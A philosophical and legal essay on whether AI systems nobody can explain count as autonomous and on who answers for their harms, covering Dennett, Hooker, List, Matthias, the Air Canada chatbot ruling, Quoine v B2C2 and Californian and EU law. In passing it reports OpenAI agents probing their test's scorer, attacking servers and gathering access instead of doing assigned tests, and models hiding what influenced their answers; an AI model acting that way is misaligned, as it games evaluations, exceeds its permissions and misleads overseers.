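Researchers could combine the two tasks. While the vacuum cleaner is in the bedroom, someone moves its charging station from the kitchen to the hall and blocks its usual route to the kitchen with a box, leaving a longer route open. Participants who expect the robot to go to the hall are relying on where the station actually is and ignoring what the robot has registered. Those who expect it to run into the box are attributing a false belief and a fixed habit to it. Only those who expect it to take the longer route to the kitchen are assuming both that it has a false belief and that it acts sensibly on that belief. The researchers could then explain the robot's software to half of the participants and see whether their predictions change.

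## Whether being unexplained is a reason to call a system autonomous

One argument that people are right to see an unexplained machine as acting for itself starts from how people see one another. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, attributes to Daniel Dennett the idea that people call one another free because human behaviour has become too complex for them to explain in any other way. By this reasoning, a machine would become a candidate for agency only when its behaviour was too complex to explain mechanistically.

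Set out in steps, with "free" meaning self-governing, the argument is:

1. People are right to call human beings free because human behaviour is too complex to explain mechanically.
2. The behaviour of some machines is now too complex to explain mechanically as well.
3. If a feature justifies calling human beings free, it also justifies calling a machine free if the machine has that feature.
4. Therefore, people would be right to call those machines free.

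Treating being unexplained as a reason to call a system autonomous goes further than Hooker's summary in two ways. First, he makes being unexplained a requirement for agency, and meeting a requirement may not be enough. Second, his summary describes why people call each other free, and the cause of a belief need not justify it. If ignorance of mechanisms merely causes the belief, people will tend to call puzzling machines free too, as some experiments suggest they do, and they could be wrong about both people and machines.

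### Dennett on mechanism and freedom

Hooker cites Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves* (2003) without giving a page. Thirty years earlier, Dennett had attacked a principle the argument depends on. His essay "Mechanism and Responsibility", which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*, describes a man who seems normal except that he cannot, or will not, say the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred. A layman suspects that the man has bet someone he can go a year without saying it. Then a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain, and both explanations seem to fail.

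Some philosophers concluded that a mechanistic explanation always displaces an explanation by reasons. Dennett quotes John Hospers, who wrote that the more people know about the causes of someone's behaviour, the more they tend to excuse it. He also quotes Norman Malcolm, who thought that a complete theory of the nervous system would refute explanations by purpose. The argument from opacity depends on a principle of this kind, because if people could explain an action mechanically and still call it free, the lack of an explanation would not affect whether it was free. Dennett calls the principle false and says it seems plausible only because people focus on the wrong features of the examples used to support it.

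The lesion does rule out the bet as an explanation, because the man would have been unable to say "father" whether or not he had made a bet. The fact that the lesion is a mechanism is probably not the reason. If a healthy man had made the same bet, a surgeon could in principle trace the nerve signals that kept him silent, but the bet would still explain his silence, because without it he would have spoken.

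One sentence of the essay comes close to what Hooker attributes to Dennett. In it, Dennett recommends the intentional stance for systems "too complex to be dealt with effectively from the other stances", but he recommends it as a way to predict their behaviour. His example is a chess computer with a fixed program, whose next move someone could in principle work out from its circuits. He adds that the stance is pointless if there is no reason to believe the system is rational.

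*Freedom Evolves* doesn't seem to support Hooker's reading either. In a passage that the philosopher Christian List (2024) quotes in *Can AI systems have free will?*, Dennett writes that a person consists of about a hundred trillion cells, each a "mindless mechanism". The more scientists learn about brains, he continues, the surer they become that there is no extra ingredient. He still believed that people were free. *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered*, a philosophy thesis, also reads him as reconciling mechanistic explanations with explanations by beliefs and desires. Hooker's attribution therefore fits Dennett's advice about prediction much better than his view of freedom. The later version of the article, by Hooker and Kim (2019), also called *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, does not mention Dennett.

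### Weather, random numbers and a broken clock

The argument could still be sound even if Dennett never held it. But many things behave in ways that nobody can explain in detail, yet have no claim to autonomy. Meteorologists know the physical laws that govern air, but none could say why a gust tore a tile from one roof and not the next. Dennett uses the weather as an example of where the intentional stance is useless, since attributing plans to the wind doesn't help a forecaster.

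Some random number generators work by timing the particles that a radioactive sample emits. On the usual interpretation of quantum physics, nothing about the sample explains why it emitted a particle in one second and not the next, so even perfect instruments would never let anyone explain the output. If lacking an explanation were enough to make a system autonomous, such a generator would be one of the most autonomous machines there are.

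A broken clock is more like the robotaxis and chatbots, because somebody built it for a purpose and it does something else. If a church clock sometimes strikes thirteen and the clockmaker takes it apart without finding out why, the sensible conclusion is that it has a fault nobody has found.

A defender of the argument could also require the behaviour to look purposeful. This would exclude the wind, the generator and the clock but include OpenAI's agents, which spent days looking for information about their test's scorer. However, it would make the missing explanation redundant. Suppose researchers traced every computation behind the agents' search. If the agents still counted as self-governing, their purposeful behaviour was sufficient. If they no longer counted, the researchers would have ended the agents' autonomy merely by learning about them.

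A more modest defence treats the missing explanation as evidence, at least when designers have already ruled out ordinary faults. In terms of probability:

new odds = old odds × P(no explanation found | self-governing) / P(no explanation found | not self-governing)

Failure to explain a network's odd behaviour is at present weak evidence that the network governs itself, because designers usually can't fully explain the odd behaviour of networks with no aims of their own either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that designers would fail to find a full mechanistic explanation for 98 in 100 odd behaviours of a self-governing network, and for 95 in 100 odd behaviours of a network without aims. A failure then multiplies the odds of self-governance by only 98/95, or about 1.03. It would be strong evidence only if designers could usually explain the networks without aims, so better tools would make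 each remaining failure more informative.

### What happens when somebody finds the explanation

The same behaviour can be unexplained to one person and explained to another, so if autonomy depended on being unexplained, it would vary from person to person. The lift that stopped at an empty fourth floor would be autonomous for the passenger but not for the designers, who had traced the stop to an old Monday meeting in its training records. Limiting the claim to "autonomous for the passenger" would not help, because that phrase describes her ignorance, which is no reason to treat the lift differently.

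Being unexplained is still a poor test of autonomy if the observer is ideal, with unlimited time and knowledge. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* points out that, if everything is physical, the laws of physics could in principle be enough to predict human beings in full. The ideal observer could then explain people as well as machines, and only events that involve real chance would remain unexplained. By this test, a random number generator driven by radioactive decay would be more autonomous than its owner.

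If a system were autonomous because its behaviour was unexplained, it would also lose that autonomy as people came to understand it. The GPT-4o models that gave harmful answers would have become less autonomous when OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona feature, although finding it did not change the models' weights.

Malcolm was willing to accept something similar about people. In his own essay in Watson's collection, he imagined a boy running after a ball, and a technician who could predict every movement of the boy's limbs from the boy's nervous system without considering where the ball was. If technicians did this on a large scale, Malcolm thought, people would stop seeing others as acting on desires and intentions. But he also saw that nobody could consistently accept this about themselves, because they would have to deny having any reasons for accepting it. He ended by admitting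 he had not proved that explanations based on the nervous system are incompatible with those based on desires and intentions.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, gives a better reason to look beyond mechanisms. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sights and smells. Biologists may be able to explain each episode chemically, but Bennett doubts that any single chemical explanation would cover all the food-seeking and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it some covers every episode. By contrast, a single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so attributing desires to it adds nothing.

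Bennett's condition depends on whether a single mechanism unites the behaviour, not on whether anyone has discovered that mechanism. Waymo attributed 12 citations for passing school buses to one conflict between two priorities, so saying that the cars wanted to get past adds little. OpenAI's agents searched files, exchanged messages and attacked servers, and it is hard to say what these activities had in common without mentioning a goal. Bennett's condition therefore gives a reason to attribute goals to the agents. It leaves open whether the goals were their own, since an agent can pursue a goal that somebody else gave it.

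### Acting for coherent reasons

Hooker rejects the view he attributes to Dennett. He and Kim define an autonomous action as behaviour that has, at least potentially, two explanations. One is causal, in terms of biology, an algorithm or a neural network, for example. The other is that the behaviour results from deliberation in which the agent gives reasons. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only the first kind. Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both, because nerves and muscles produce it and the person may have heard that it works. The reasons don't have to be good, but they must be coherent enough to explain the behaviour, and it must be reasonable to attribute them to the agent.

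On this test, knowing how a system works never counts against its autonomy. Hooker imagines a housework robot whose owner knows its program so well that, with enough computing power, he could deduce what it would do in any situation. One day it leaves the dishes unwashed. When he asks why, it answers that its joints are beginning to rust and that its mechanic advised it to avoid water until it has a rustproof coating. Hooker thinks the owner can rationally regard the robot as an agent if he can routinely have such exchanges with it.

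This requires some transparency, because the owner must be able to find out whether the robot has reasons and what they are. Hooker doesn't ask for complete transparency, since people are often inscrutable too. But the 2019 version calls transparency and explainability "essential characteristics" of an autonomous machine. If Hooker and Kim are right, a machine has a weaker claim to autonomy when nobody can discover its reasons, which is the opposite of what the argument from opacity concludes.

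They also consider a neural network's output a cause of a robot's behaviour, not a reason for it. They illustrate the difference with a driver who avoids a bridge where he once had an accident. If he can explain that crossing it makes him nervous and that he dislikes feeling nervous, he acts for a reason. If he simply avoids it, the memory is only a cause. A network that only turns camera images into steering commands would therefore fail their test, however surprising its driving.

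Language models make the test harder to apply because they can produce fluent reasons for almost anything. In experiments with planted hints, models often left out what had influenced their answers. The housework robot might say it stopped washing up to avoid rust when the actual cause was an accident of its training. Its owner could check by having the coating applied and seeing whether the robot starts washing up again. Hooker and Kim do not describe such a check, but without one it is hard to know whether it is reasonable to think the robot acted for the reason it gave.

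A more serious difficulty with their theory is that they count morality as part of coherence. They argue that if a reason justifies an action for one person, it must justify it for everyone to whom the reason applies. Someone who lies whenever it is convenient must therefore accept that everyone may do so. But if everyone did, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would achieve nothing. Hooker and Kim conclude that the liar's reasons contradict themselves and so cannot explain the lie, which is therefore not an autonomous action.

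Their theory would probably not count the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as autonomous, since test scores would mean nothing if everyone cheated, but it might count the agent that refused. It would also imply that a human burglar does not act autonomously, which is hard to believe. Hooker partly accepts this consequence and suggests that ethics would be better off without the notion of responsibility. A simpler theory would keep the test of two explanations and drop the claim that immoral reasons explain nothing. "It was convenient" explains a lie even if the liar would not want everyone to lie for that reason.

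### Control over one's own behaviour

In *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on the ethics of AI, Wheeler defines autonomy as control over one's own behaviour. A thing lacks autonomy to the extent that outside forces control what it does. But it can be autonomous without controlling everything that influences it. For example, a skilled footballer who cannot control the wind can still use it to bend a free kick into the goal.

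Wheeler takes three measures of this control from the philosopher Margaret Boden:

- how far the system's own past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour;
- how far those mechanisms arise from the system itself and not from outside design;
- how far the system can reflect on these mechanisms and change them.

Craig Reynolds's computer simulation of flocking birds illustrates the second measure. Each bird follows three rules. Roughly, it avoids getting too close to its neighbours, avoids getting too far from them, and matches their speed. Although no rule refers to a flock, the flock stays together around obstacles.

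Wheeler treats the measures as the axes of a space and counts a system as more autonomous the further along them it lies. He acknowledges that slime moulds and some chemical reactions also organise themselves, so self-organisation is not enough for the autonomy of an agent. He also thinks that a fully autonomous agent would have to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it from experience.

None of these measures depends on whether anyone understands the system. Reynolds wrote the birds' rules himself, and their flocking is still self-organised. But a network that learns from examples scores higher on the first measure than a program someone wrote line by line, and is also harder to explain. Learning causes both, which may be why opacity looks like evidence of autonomy.

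Wheeler himself regards the opacity of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as a reason for caution. Christian Szegedy and colleagues took a network that had learned to distinguish pictures of cars from other pictures, and altered some of the car pictures too slightly for people to notice. The network no longer classified them as cars. Designers can add such pictures to the training data, but Wheeler compares this to flattening a lump under a carpet, which may reappear somewhere else. Networks sometimes classify things differently from the way people do, and people cannot tell why.

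Wheeler also recognises a milder kind of autonomy, which a system has when people hand over control to it in some area. He thinks even this kind requires the system to sort things reliably into the categories that matter to people, such as combatants and civilians. An unexplained classification is therefore a reason to hesitate before handing over control, but it doesn't support the claim that the system is self-governing.

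The account is weakest on what makes an experience or a plan the system's own. A driverless car's network usually learns before the car goes into service, from data that its maker selected, and the whole fleet may receive the same weights, so it is odd to call this the individual car's experience. Wheeler admits that we need an account of the self to say what makes a life-plan an agent's own, and he leaves that problem open. He could reply that people do not choose their upbringing either. But people can later question what their upbringing taught them, and if a machine could do the same with its training, it would be much more plausible to call its aims its own.

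### Choosing between alternatives

According to List, free will has three conditions. The system must act on beliefs and desires in pursuit of goals, it must sometimes have alternative actions to choose from, and its beliefs, desires or intentions must make the difference to what it does. He treats these conditions as jointly necessary and sufficient, perhaps with some fine-tuning. To decide whether a system meets them, he asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to view it that way.

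List argues that a computer that follows fixed rules can have alternatives at one level of description and lack them at another. For example, a delivery robot at a junction might be in either of two exact internal states, one from which it always turns left and one from which it always turns right. An engineer who knows the exact state sees only one possible outcome, while someone who knows only that the robot is at the junction and looking for a quick route sees two. List places choice at this less detailed level, which is also where people explain one another's behaviour.

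He explains control with the example of a committee member who raises an arm to vote "yes". Without that intention, the arm would have stayed down. With the same intention in slightly different circumstances, the arm would still have gone up, even if the exact brain state had been different. The intention therefore explains the movement better than the exact brain state does.

List denies that free will requires unpredictability. For example, he never orders alcoholic drinks in restaurants because he dislikes them. His friends can predict this because they know his reasons, but the choice is still his. He also thinks the demand for explainable AI gives developers a reason to build systems with stable beliefs and goals. Like Hooker and Kim, he expects free or autonomous machines to be easier to explain in terms of reasons.

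List argues that a good explanation can be evidence of a real capacity without being the capacity itself, just as a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive. So although this approach may seem to make free will depend on the observer, on List's view a machine would not lose its free will when engineers discovered its mechanism.

However, List again relies on opacity when he discusses simpler machines. He denies free will to thermostats and chess computers because people can explain them without mentioning choice. He allows that an AI system might qualify if it were so complex that such explanations were practically infeasible, but what is feasible depends on the tools available. His treatment of chess computers is doubtful for the same reason. He redescribes the computer as a rule that assigns the next position to every board position, but nobody could write out that rule as a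 table for a strong program.

List would do better to rely on his example of the vote. A scientist who knew the committee member's exact brain state would still have a reason to mention the intention, because the intention also covers all the other brain states that would have raised the arm. This reason resembles Bennett's, and it still holds once the mechanism is known.

List's conclusion is also more modest than the term "free will" suggests. He separates free will from consciousness, and from moral responsibility, which he thinks requires an understanding of morality. His conditions don't require a system to set its own goals, so a military drone that chooses how to respond to threats along a coastline could have free will in his sense even though its owners told it to guard the coast.

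### Rational about means and silent about ends

Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, argue that neither the design stance nor the intentional stance fits artificial systems that people interact with socially. The design stance leaves out that these machines choose means rationally within their field. The intentional stance credits them with too much, because it stops working outside that field. They add that the intentional stance can lead people to treat a machine as morally responsible, although Dennett reserved a separate "personal stance" for moral questions.

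Strasser and Wilby's alternative, the AI-stance, treats a machine as fully rational about means and not rational at all about ends. The machine may be better than any person at finding a way to reach a goal, but it cannot compare or reconsider goals. This argument is about what the machine can do, so it would apply equally to a machine that everybody understood. Strasser and Wilby bring in unpredictability only when they raise the possibility that people who cannot anticipate what a machine will do deserve a smaller share of the responsibility for a joint action.

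Dennett's intentional stance may already cover what the AI-stance is meant to provide. Dennett recommends first assuming that a system is perfectly rational, then correcting that assumption as particular weaknesses appear. The AI-stance could be the intentional stance with one large correction. The description of machines as "completely silent" about ends is also out of date. Agents built on language models now work in many fields, and some of OpenAI's agents gave up their assigned tests to gather access for the group. Even if those agents were following a habit from training and not reconsidering their goals, their behaviour does not fit that description.

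### Who benefits from the word "autonomous"

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects to the label for a different reason. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, the slides for a talk, she describes AI as a corporate product and warns that it is often a means to "blur accountability". She defines responsibility as something that the members of a society assign to one another, and says that robots are not their peers. A company that calls its product autonomous may therefore appear to pass its duties to something that cannot carry them. Bryson calls large language models "by no means autonomous", but she also writes of "software acting autonomously" when discussing European law, so she must be objecting to the stronger sense of the word.

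She also reports a 2024 pilot study in which making a humanoid robot more transparent improved people's understanding of it. People saw the more transparent robot as less autonomous and had a stronger sense that humans were in control. This is some preliminary evidence that explanations make people less likely to see a system as autonomous, but it cannot show which judgement of the robot's autonomy was correct.

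A company could misuse the word "autonomous" even if it were true of the product. Employers often have to answer for what their employees do at work, although the employees govern themselves, so granting that a machine governs itself would not automatically release its maker from responsibility. Bryson can reply that nothing obliges a society to build machines that it would have to treat as peers, or to treat its present machines that way. This is a good argument about what status to give machines, but it doesn't settle how they work or whether makers can fairly be blamed for what they could not predict. The philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned whether they can in 2004.

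### What a user may do

An ordinary user may take the intentional stance whenever it helps her predict what a machine will do. A pedestrian may use it to predict what a driverless car will do, as long as she keeps checking whether the car slows down. If the car does something that serves no goal she can think of, she should suspect a fault and stay out of its way.

Hooker would say the stance can commit people to more than this. He argues that people who choose to interact with machines as agents must, to be rational, regard them as agents and accept duties towards them. On his view, the owner of the housework robot could not ethically throw it away just because he wanted a new one. But a chess player who predicts a computer's moves by asking what it is trying to do is not exchanging reasons with it, and can still switch it off mid-game. Hooker's argument applies, at most, to people who ask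 a machine to justify itself and accept its answers as they would a colleague's. He builds on an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, and says he is not certain that it holds for anything except human beings.

A user's inability to explain an action does not show that a machine was its source, since an action that resulted from a remote worker's wrong answer would puzzle her just as much. She can say for convenience that the car "decided" to pass the school bus and still send her complaint to the company.

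### What a designer may do

Designers may also use the intentional stance, but they have less excuse than users for stopping there, because they can change the instructions, the training data or the network itself. If the stance leads them to suspect that OpenAI's agents acted on a false belief about their scorer, they can correct the belief and see what changes, an experiment that users usually cannot run.

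To tell whether a system governs itself, designers need evidence about its aims. They could change the reason it gives for an action and see whether the action changes. They could also test whether it keeps pursuing an aim in situations unlike its training, and whether it can give up an aim when it meets a good argument against it. The GPT-4o models that gave harmful answers would probably do badly on these tests, since nobody could identify an aim that their advice served. A system that passed them all would have a serious claim to self-governance, even if its designers could explain every step.

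Designers who cannot explain a behaviour have good reason to limit what the system can do. They might require a person to approve its actions, or keep it off the internet, until they know what causes the behaviour. They can truthfully tell the public that nobody directed each step, but failing to find another cause is not enough reason to add that the system acted on its own aims.

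## How courts and legislatures treat a system nobody can explain

When a machine injures someone or costs them money, a court may have to decide who pays even though no designer can explain why the machine acted as it did. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. Courts and legislatures have mostly held someone responsible anyway, and they have seldom needed to decide whether the machine governed itself.

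### A lift that learns in use

Matthias set out the philosophical doubt in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that a person is justly responsible only for what she controls. To have control, she must know the relevant facts and be free to choose among alternatives.

With ordinary machines, somebody meets this condition. The maker passes control of the machine to the operator by providing instructions that describe what it does in normal use. In Matthias's example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because users cannot be expected to allow for that.

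Matthias thinks this arrangement fails for machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. He describes a lift system in an office tower that adapts to traffic. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it should keep idle lifts waiting there, and afterwards it should stop. It learns this by trial and error, so it cannot work without making some mistakes. Suppose an executive waits half an hour for a lift on the 34th floor and misses a meeting, which costs the company a great deal. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waits will approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait, because the system had changed its own settings since the sale.

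He adds that people often cannot supervise such machines, which may be too fast or have information people lack. He also argues that society can't give the machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. He concludes that nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible, and calls this the responsibility gap.

Matthias's argument does not require the lift to have aims. He writes that such behaviour "must be attributed to the machine itself", but his reason is that no person controlled it, and he sets aside whether machines are really intelligent. The responsibility gap would be just as wide for a learning machine with no more purposes than a thermostat. So even if he is right, his argument does not strengthen the case that the lift governs itself.

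His premise about learning in use also applies to fewer machines than it might seem. Developers commonly freeze a network's weights before release, so they can test the same version that customers will use. They still cannot test it in every situation, so a weaker form of the premise still holds.

### What a maker can answer for

The usual reply is that the manufacturer could not predict the executive's wait but did control other things, such as whether to sell a lift that learns by trial and error, what to tell the buyer, and how long a call could go unanswered. A fixed rule sending a lift to any call older than five minutes would have prevented the half-hour wait even if nobody had foreseen it.

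Matthias anticipates part of this. In a footnote he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point" and suggests that there may have been no safer system to sell. The manufacturer's responsibility seems closer to the main point than he admits, since someone who lets a large dog loose in a playground is to blame when it knocks over a child, even if they could not predict which one.

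He also dismisses statistical predictions, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost optimally doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. But responsibility rarely depends on a guarantee. If a manufacturer knows roughly how often its lifts strand people, it can decide whether that risk is acceptable, and an insurer can price it.

The reply is weaker when the manufacturer has been careful. If it tested the lift, limited the waits and warned the buyer, and harm still occurred in a way nobody could have foreseen, there may be nobody to blame. The law can still make somebody pay, because many legal systems have strict liability for some kinds of harm, which requires a person to pay even if they were not at fault. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which hides this possibility.

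Strict liability compensates the victim but may not satisfy people who want somebody punished. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher called this problem a "retribution gap". It is narrower than Matthias's gap, and people already tolerate something like it. Matthias mentions a NASA technician who steers a Mars rover into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody blames the technician, and the public bears the loss.

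### Owing somebody an explanation

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, thinks discussions of responsibility focus too much on the person who acts. Responsibility also includes answerability, which means owing reasons to the people one's actions affect. He assumes, without arguing for it in this paper, that only humans can be responsible, so the reasons must come from the people who build or use the machine. Any information the machine provides about itself is useful only as far as it helps them give those reasons.

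The executive could ask why the building's owner bought a lift that experiments on its passengers, and why nobody limited how long passengers could be kept waiting. People can answer those questions without knowing what happened inside the network.

Coeckelbergh describes a judge who keeps a prisoner in jail longer on a program's recommendation and cannot explain why the program made it. In his view she fails twice, because she does not know what she is doing and because she cannot give the prisoner the reasons she owes him. Telling him why the court bought the program would not supply those reasons. His argument gives her a reason not to rely on the program, and he suggests that society should reconsider automation wherever decisions come too fast for anyone to give reasons.

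In *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, Chesterman (2019) treats driverless cars mainly as a problem of managing risk, and decisions that public authorities hand over to algorithms as a problem of legitimacy. Compensation and safer software can remedy much of the harm from a traffic accident, but they do less for a prisoner who never learns why he is still in jail.

Coeckelbergh also warns that many people contribute to a system like Uber's test car, and that each may have a reason to misdescribe their part. One result is the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest operator takes the blame. A duty to explain therefore needs a way to check the explanation, and a court can provide one if it can order a company to hand over its records.

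### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, but airline employees later told him that he could not. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, he claimed the $880 difference between the fares, and Air Canada replied that he had not followed the proper procedure.

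The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. According to the law firm Lerners, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The well-known claim that the chatbot was responsible for itself is therefore Rivers's summary of the argument, and the airline may not have put it that way.

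Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. The airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from an ordinary page or the chatbot. Air Canada also pointed out that another page gave the correct rule, but Rivers saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

The airline would probably have been liable even if the chatbot had counted as a real agent, because employers are often liable for what their call-centre employees tell customers.

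To succeed in his claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, and that he relied on it and lost money. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, quotes the finding that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" and reports damages of $650.88.

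Rivers did not need an explanation of the chatbot's answer to decide the case, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was. The airline was negligent in how it checked the chatbot, and a maker or user can control such checks even when the output surprises them.

Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The decision does not bind other courts, and it did not address the hardest version of the problem, in which a company has checked its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot still gives one customer a wrong answer. That company would have a better defence against a negligence claim, and the customer might have to bear the loss.

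### Thirteen trades in Singapore

Whether a contract is enforceable can depend on what the parties knew when they made it. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) deals with contracts that two computer programs made without any human knowing at the time.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update them in the program that placed its offers. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, and the number of offers on Quoine's exchange fell.

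B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that needed a price even when the market was empty, so the firm's director, Maxime Boonen, had written in a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. On 19 April the program began offering ether at roughly the fallback price. Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

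Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine relied partly on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which a contract may be void if one party was wrong about a fundamental term and the other knew it. The court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The trial judge held that the programs had "no mind of their own" and compared them to a kitchen blender, in a passage reproduced in SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform*. He looked instead at what Boonen knew when writing the program.

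A majority of the Court of Appeal agreed, but extended the period up to when the contract was made. Otherwise a trader could discover that his program was exploiting other people's mistakes, leave it running and still plead ignorance. The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of this. Boonen had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had not thought about customers trading with borrowed ether. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contracts. Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades.

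In his dissent, Jonathan Mance considered what B2C2 would have thought if it had known about the trades as they happened. The answer was fairly clear, because when B2C2 saw them the next morning, it sent Quoine a message that began "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought it artificial to imagine people taking part in trades that both sides had chosen to leave to programs. But Mance's test has an advantage for programs that nobody can explain, since a court can apply it without knowing why the program made the offer.

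Both courts limited their reasoning to deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for computers that could "be said to have a mind of [their] own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose mental state should count when a non-deterministic program makes the contract.

Whether a program is deterministic is a poor test of whether a case is difficult. The Court of Appeal called a program deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input, and added that such a program does just what somebody programmed it to do. But a trained neural network with fixed weights can meet that definition even though no programmer chose its responses. The share-buying program that breaks ties with a random number doesn't meet it, yet its programmer understands the program completely. A learned trading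 program is difficult because its developer may have no idea why it would offer to sell an ether for 10 bitcoin.

The majority's test may still be workable in such a case because it covers the knowledge of the person running the program as well as the programmer's. A court could ask whether that person knew the program tended to profit from other people's errors and left it on. If nobody knew, the defence of mistake would fail and the contract would stand, which could be harsh on the losing side, but the court would not have to attribute a mind to the program.

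### Two Californian laws

California has barred the argument that Rivers found remarkable. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others.

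If a bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent that deletes a client's accounts, the firm cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone. It can argue that the client's own employee told the agent to clear the folder, or that no reasonable firm could have foreseen the deletion. The second argument is close to Matthias's. The law rules out his conclusion as a defence but lets defendants argue his main premise, so an injured person can still lose because the harm was unforeseeable.

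The law may change little, because Moffatt's case suggests that the defence it forbids was already weak in court. The law could matter more with a jury. In experiments, people gave an AI a large share of the blame when it had chosen a crime by itself, and jurors who did the same might let a company off too lightly.

The bill's definition of artificial intelligence mentions systems that vary in their "level of autonomy", but a court does not have to measure that level, because the defence is unavailable for a simple classifier and would also be unavailable for a machine that truly governed itself.

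Traffic law poses a more practical problem because it usually assumes a driver. Chesterman notes that under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic every moving vehicle "shall have a driver". In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver.

Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, police may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a car breaks a traffic law with its driving system engaged, starting on 1 July 2026. The manufacturer has to report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits for such cars. The notice is not itself a fine. Texas took a different approach in 2017, treating the owner of the driving system as the car's operator under traffic law.

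Autonomy matters under the Californian rule only in the engineers' sense. Somebody has to establish that the software was driving, which the car's log can usually show. This was disputed after Uber's car ran the red light in San Francisco. An officer could presumably also issue a notice when a remote worker gives the car a wrong answer, as happened in Austin in January 2026, because the driving system is still engaged. The officer would not need to know whether the worker or the software made the mistake.

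### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study several ways of dealing with harm caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons", which would make them responsible for compensating for the damage they caused.

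The Parliament reasoned in its resolution that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can be regarded as simple tools of a manufacturer, owner or user. It defined autonomy as the ability to make and carry out decisions independently of outside control, and described this ability as purely technological. This definition refers to autonomous operation rather than self-governance. The Parliament also wrote that responsibility had to lie with a human, at least for the time being.

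Unlike the Californian laws, this proposal would have required somebody to decide which machines were autonomous enough. The resolution did not say how to decide, and a machine's unpredictability would have been a tempting measure.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected to the proposal in an open letter to the Commission. They wrote that it overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do and rested on "a superficial understanding of unpredictability and self-learning capacities". They also argued that no existing form of legal personality suited a robot. Giving a robot the legal personality of a human would also give it human rights, for example, while the legal personality of a company relies on people to represent and direct it.

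A company can own property and be sued although nobody thinks it has a mind apart from its members, so a legislature could also make a robot a legal person without believing that it governs itself. The stronger objection to doing so is that a robot owns nothing unless somebody gives it funds. If its maker provided too little and the robot alone were liable, injured people would go unpaid while the maker kept its profits. Compulsory insurance could pay them without making the robot a legal person.

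The Commission did not propose electronic personhood. In October 2020 the Parliament itself stated in a resolution on AI liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

### The European presumptions

The European Union revised its rules on defective products with a new Product Liability Directive, which came into force in December 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, and a 1985 directive continues to cover older products.

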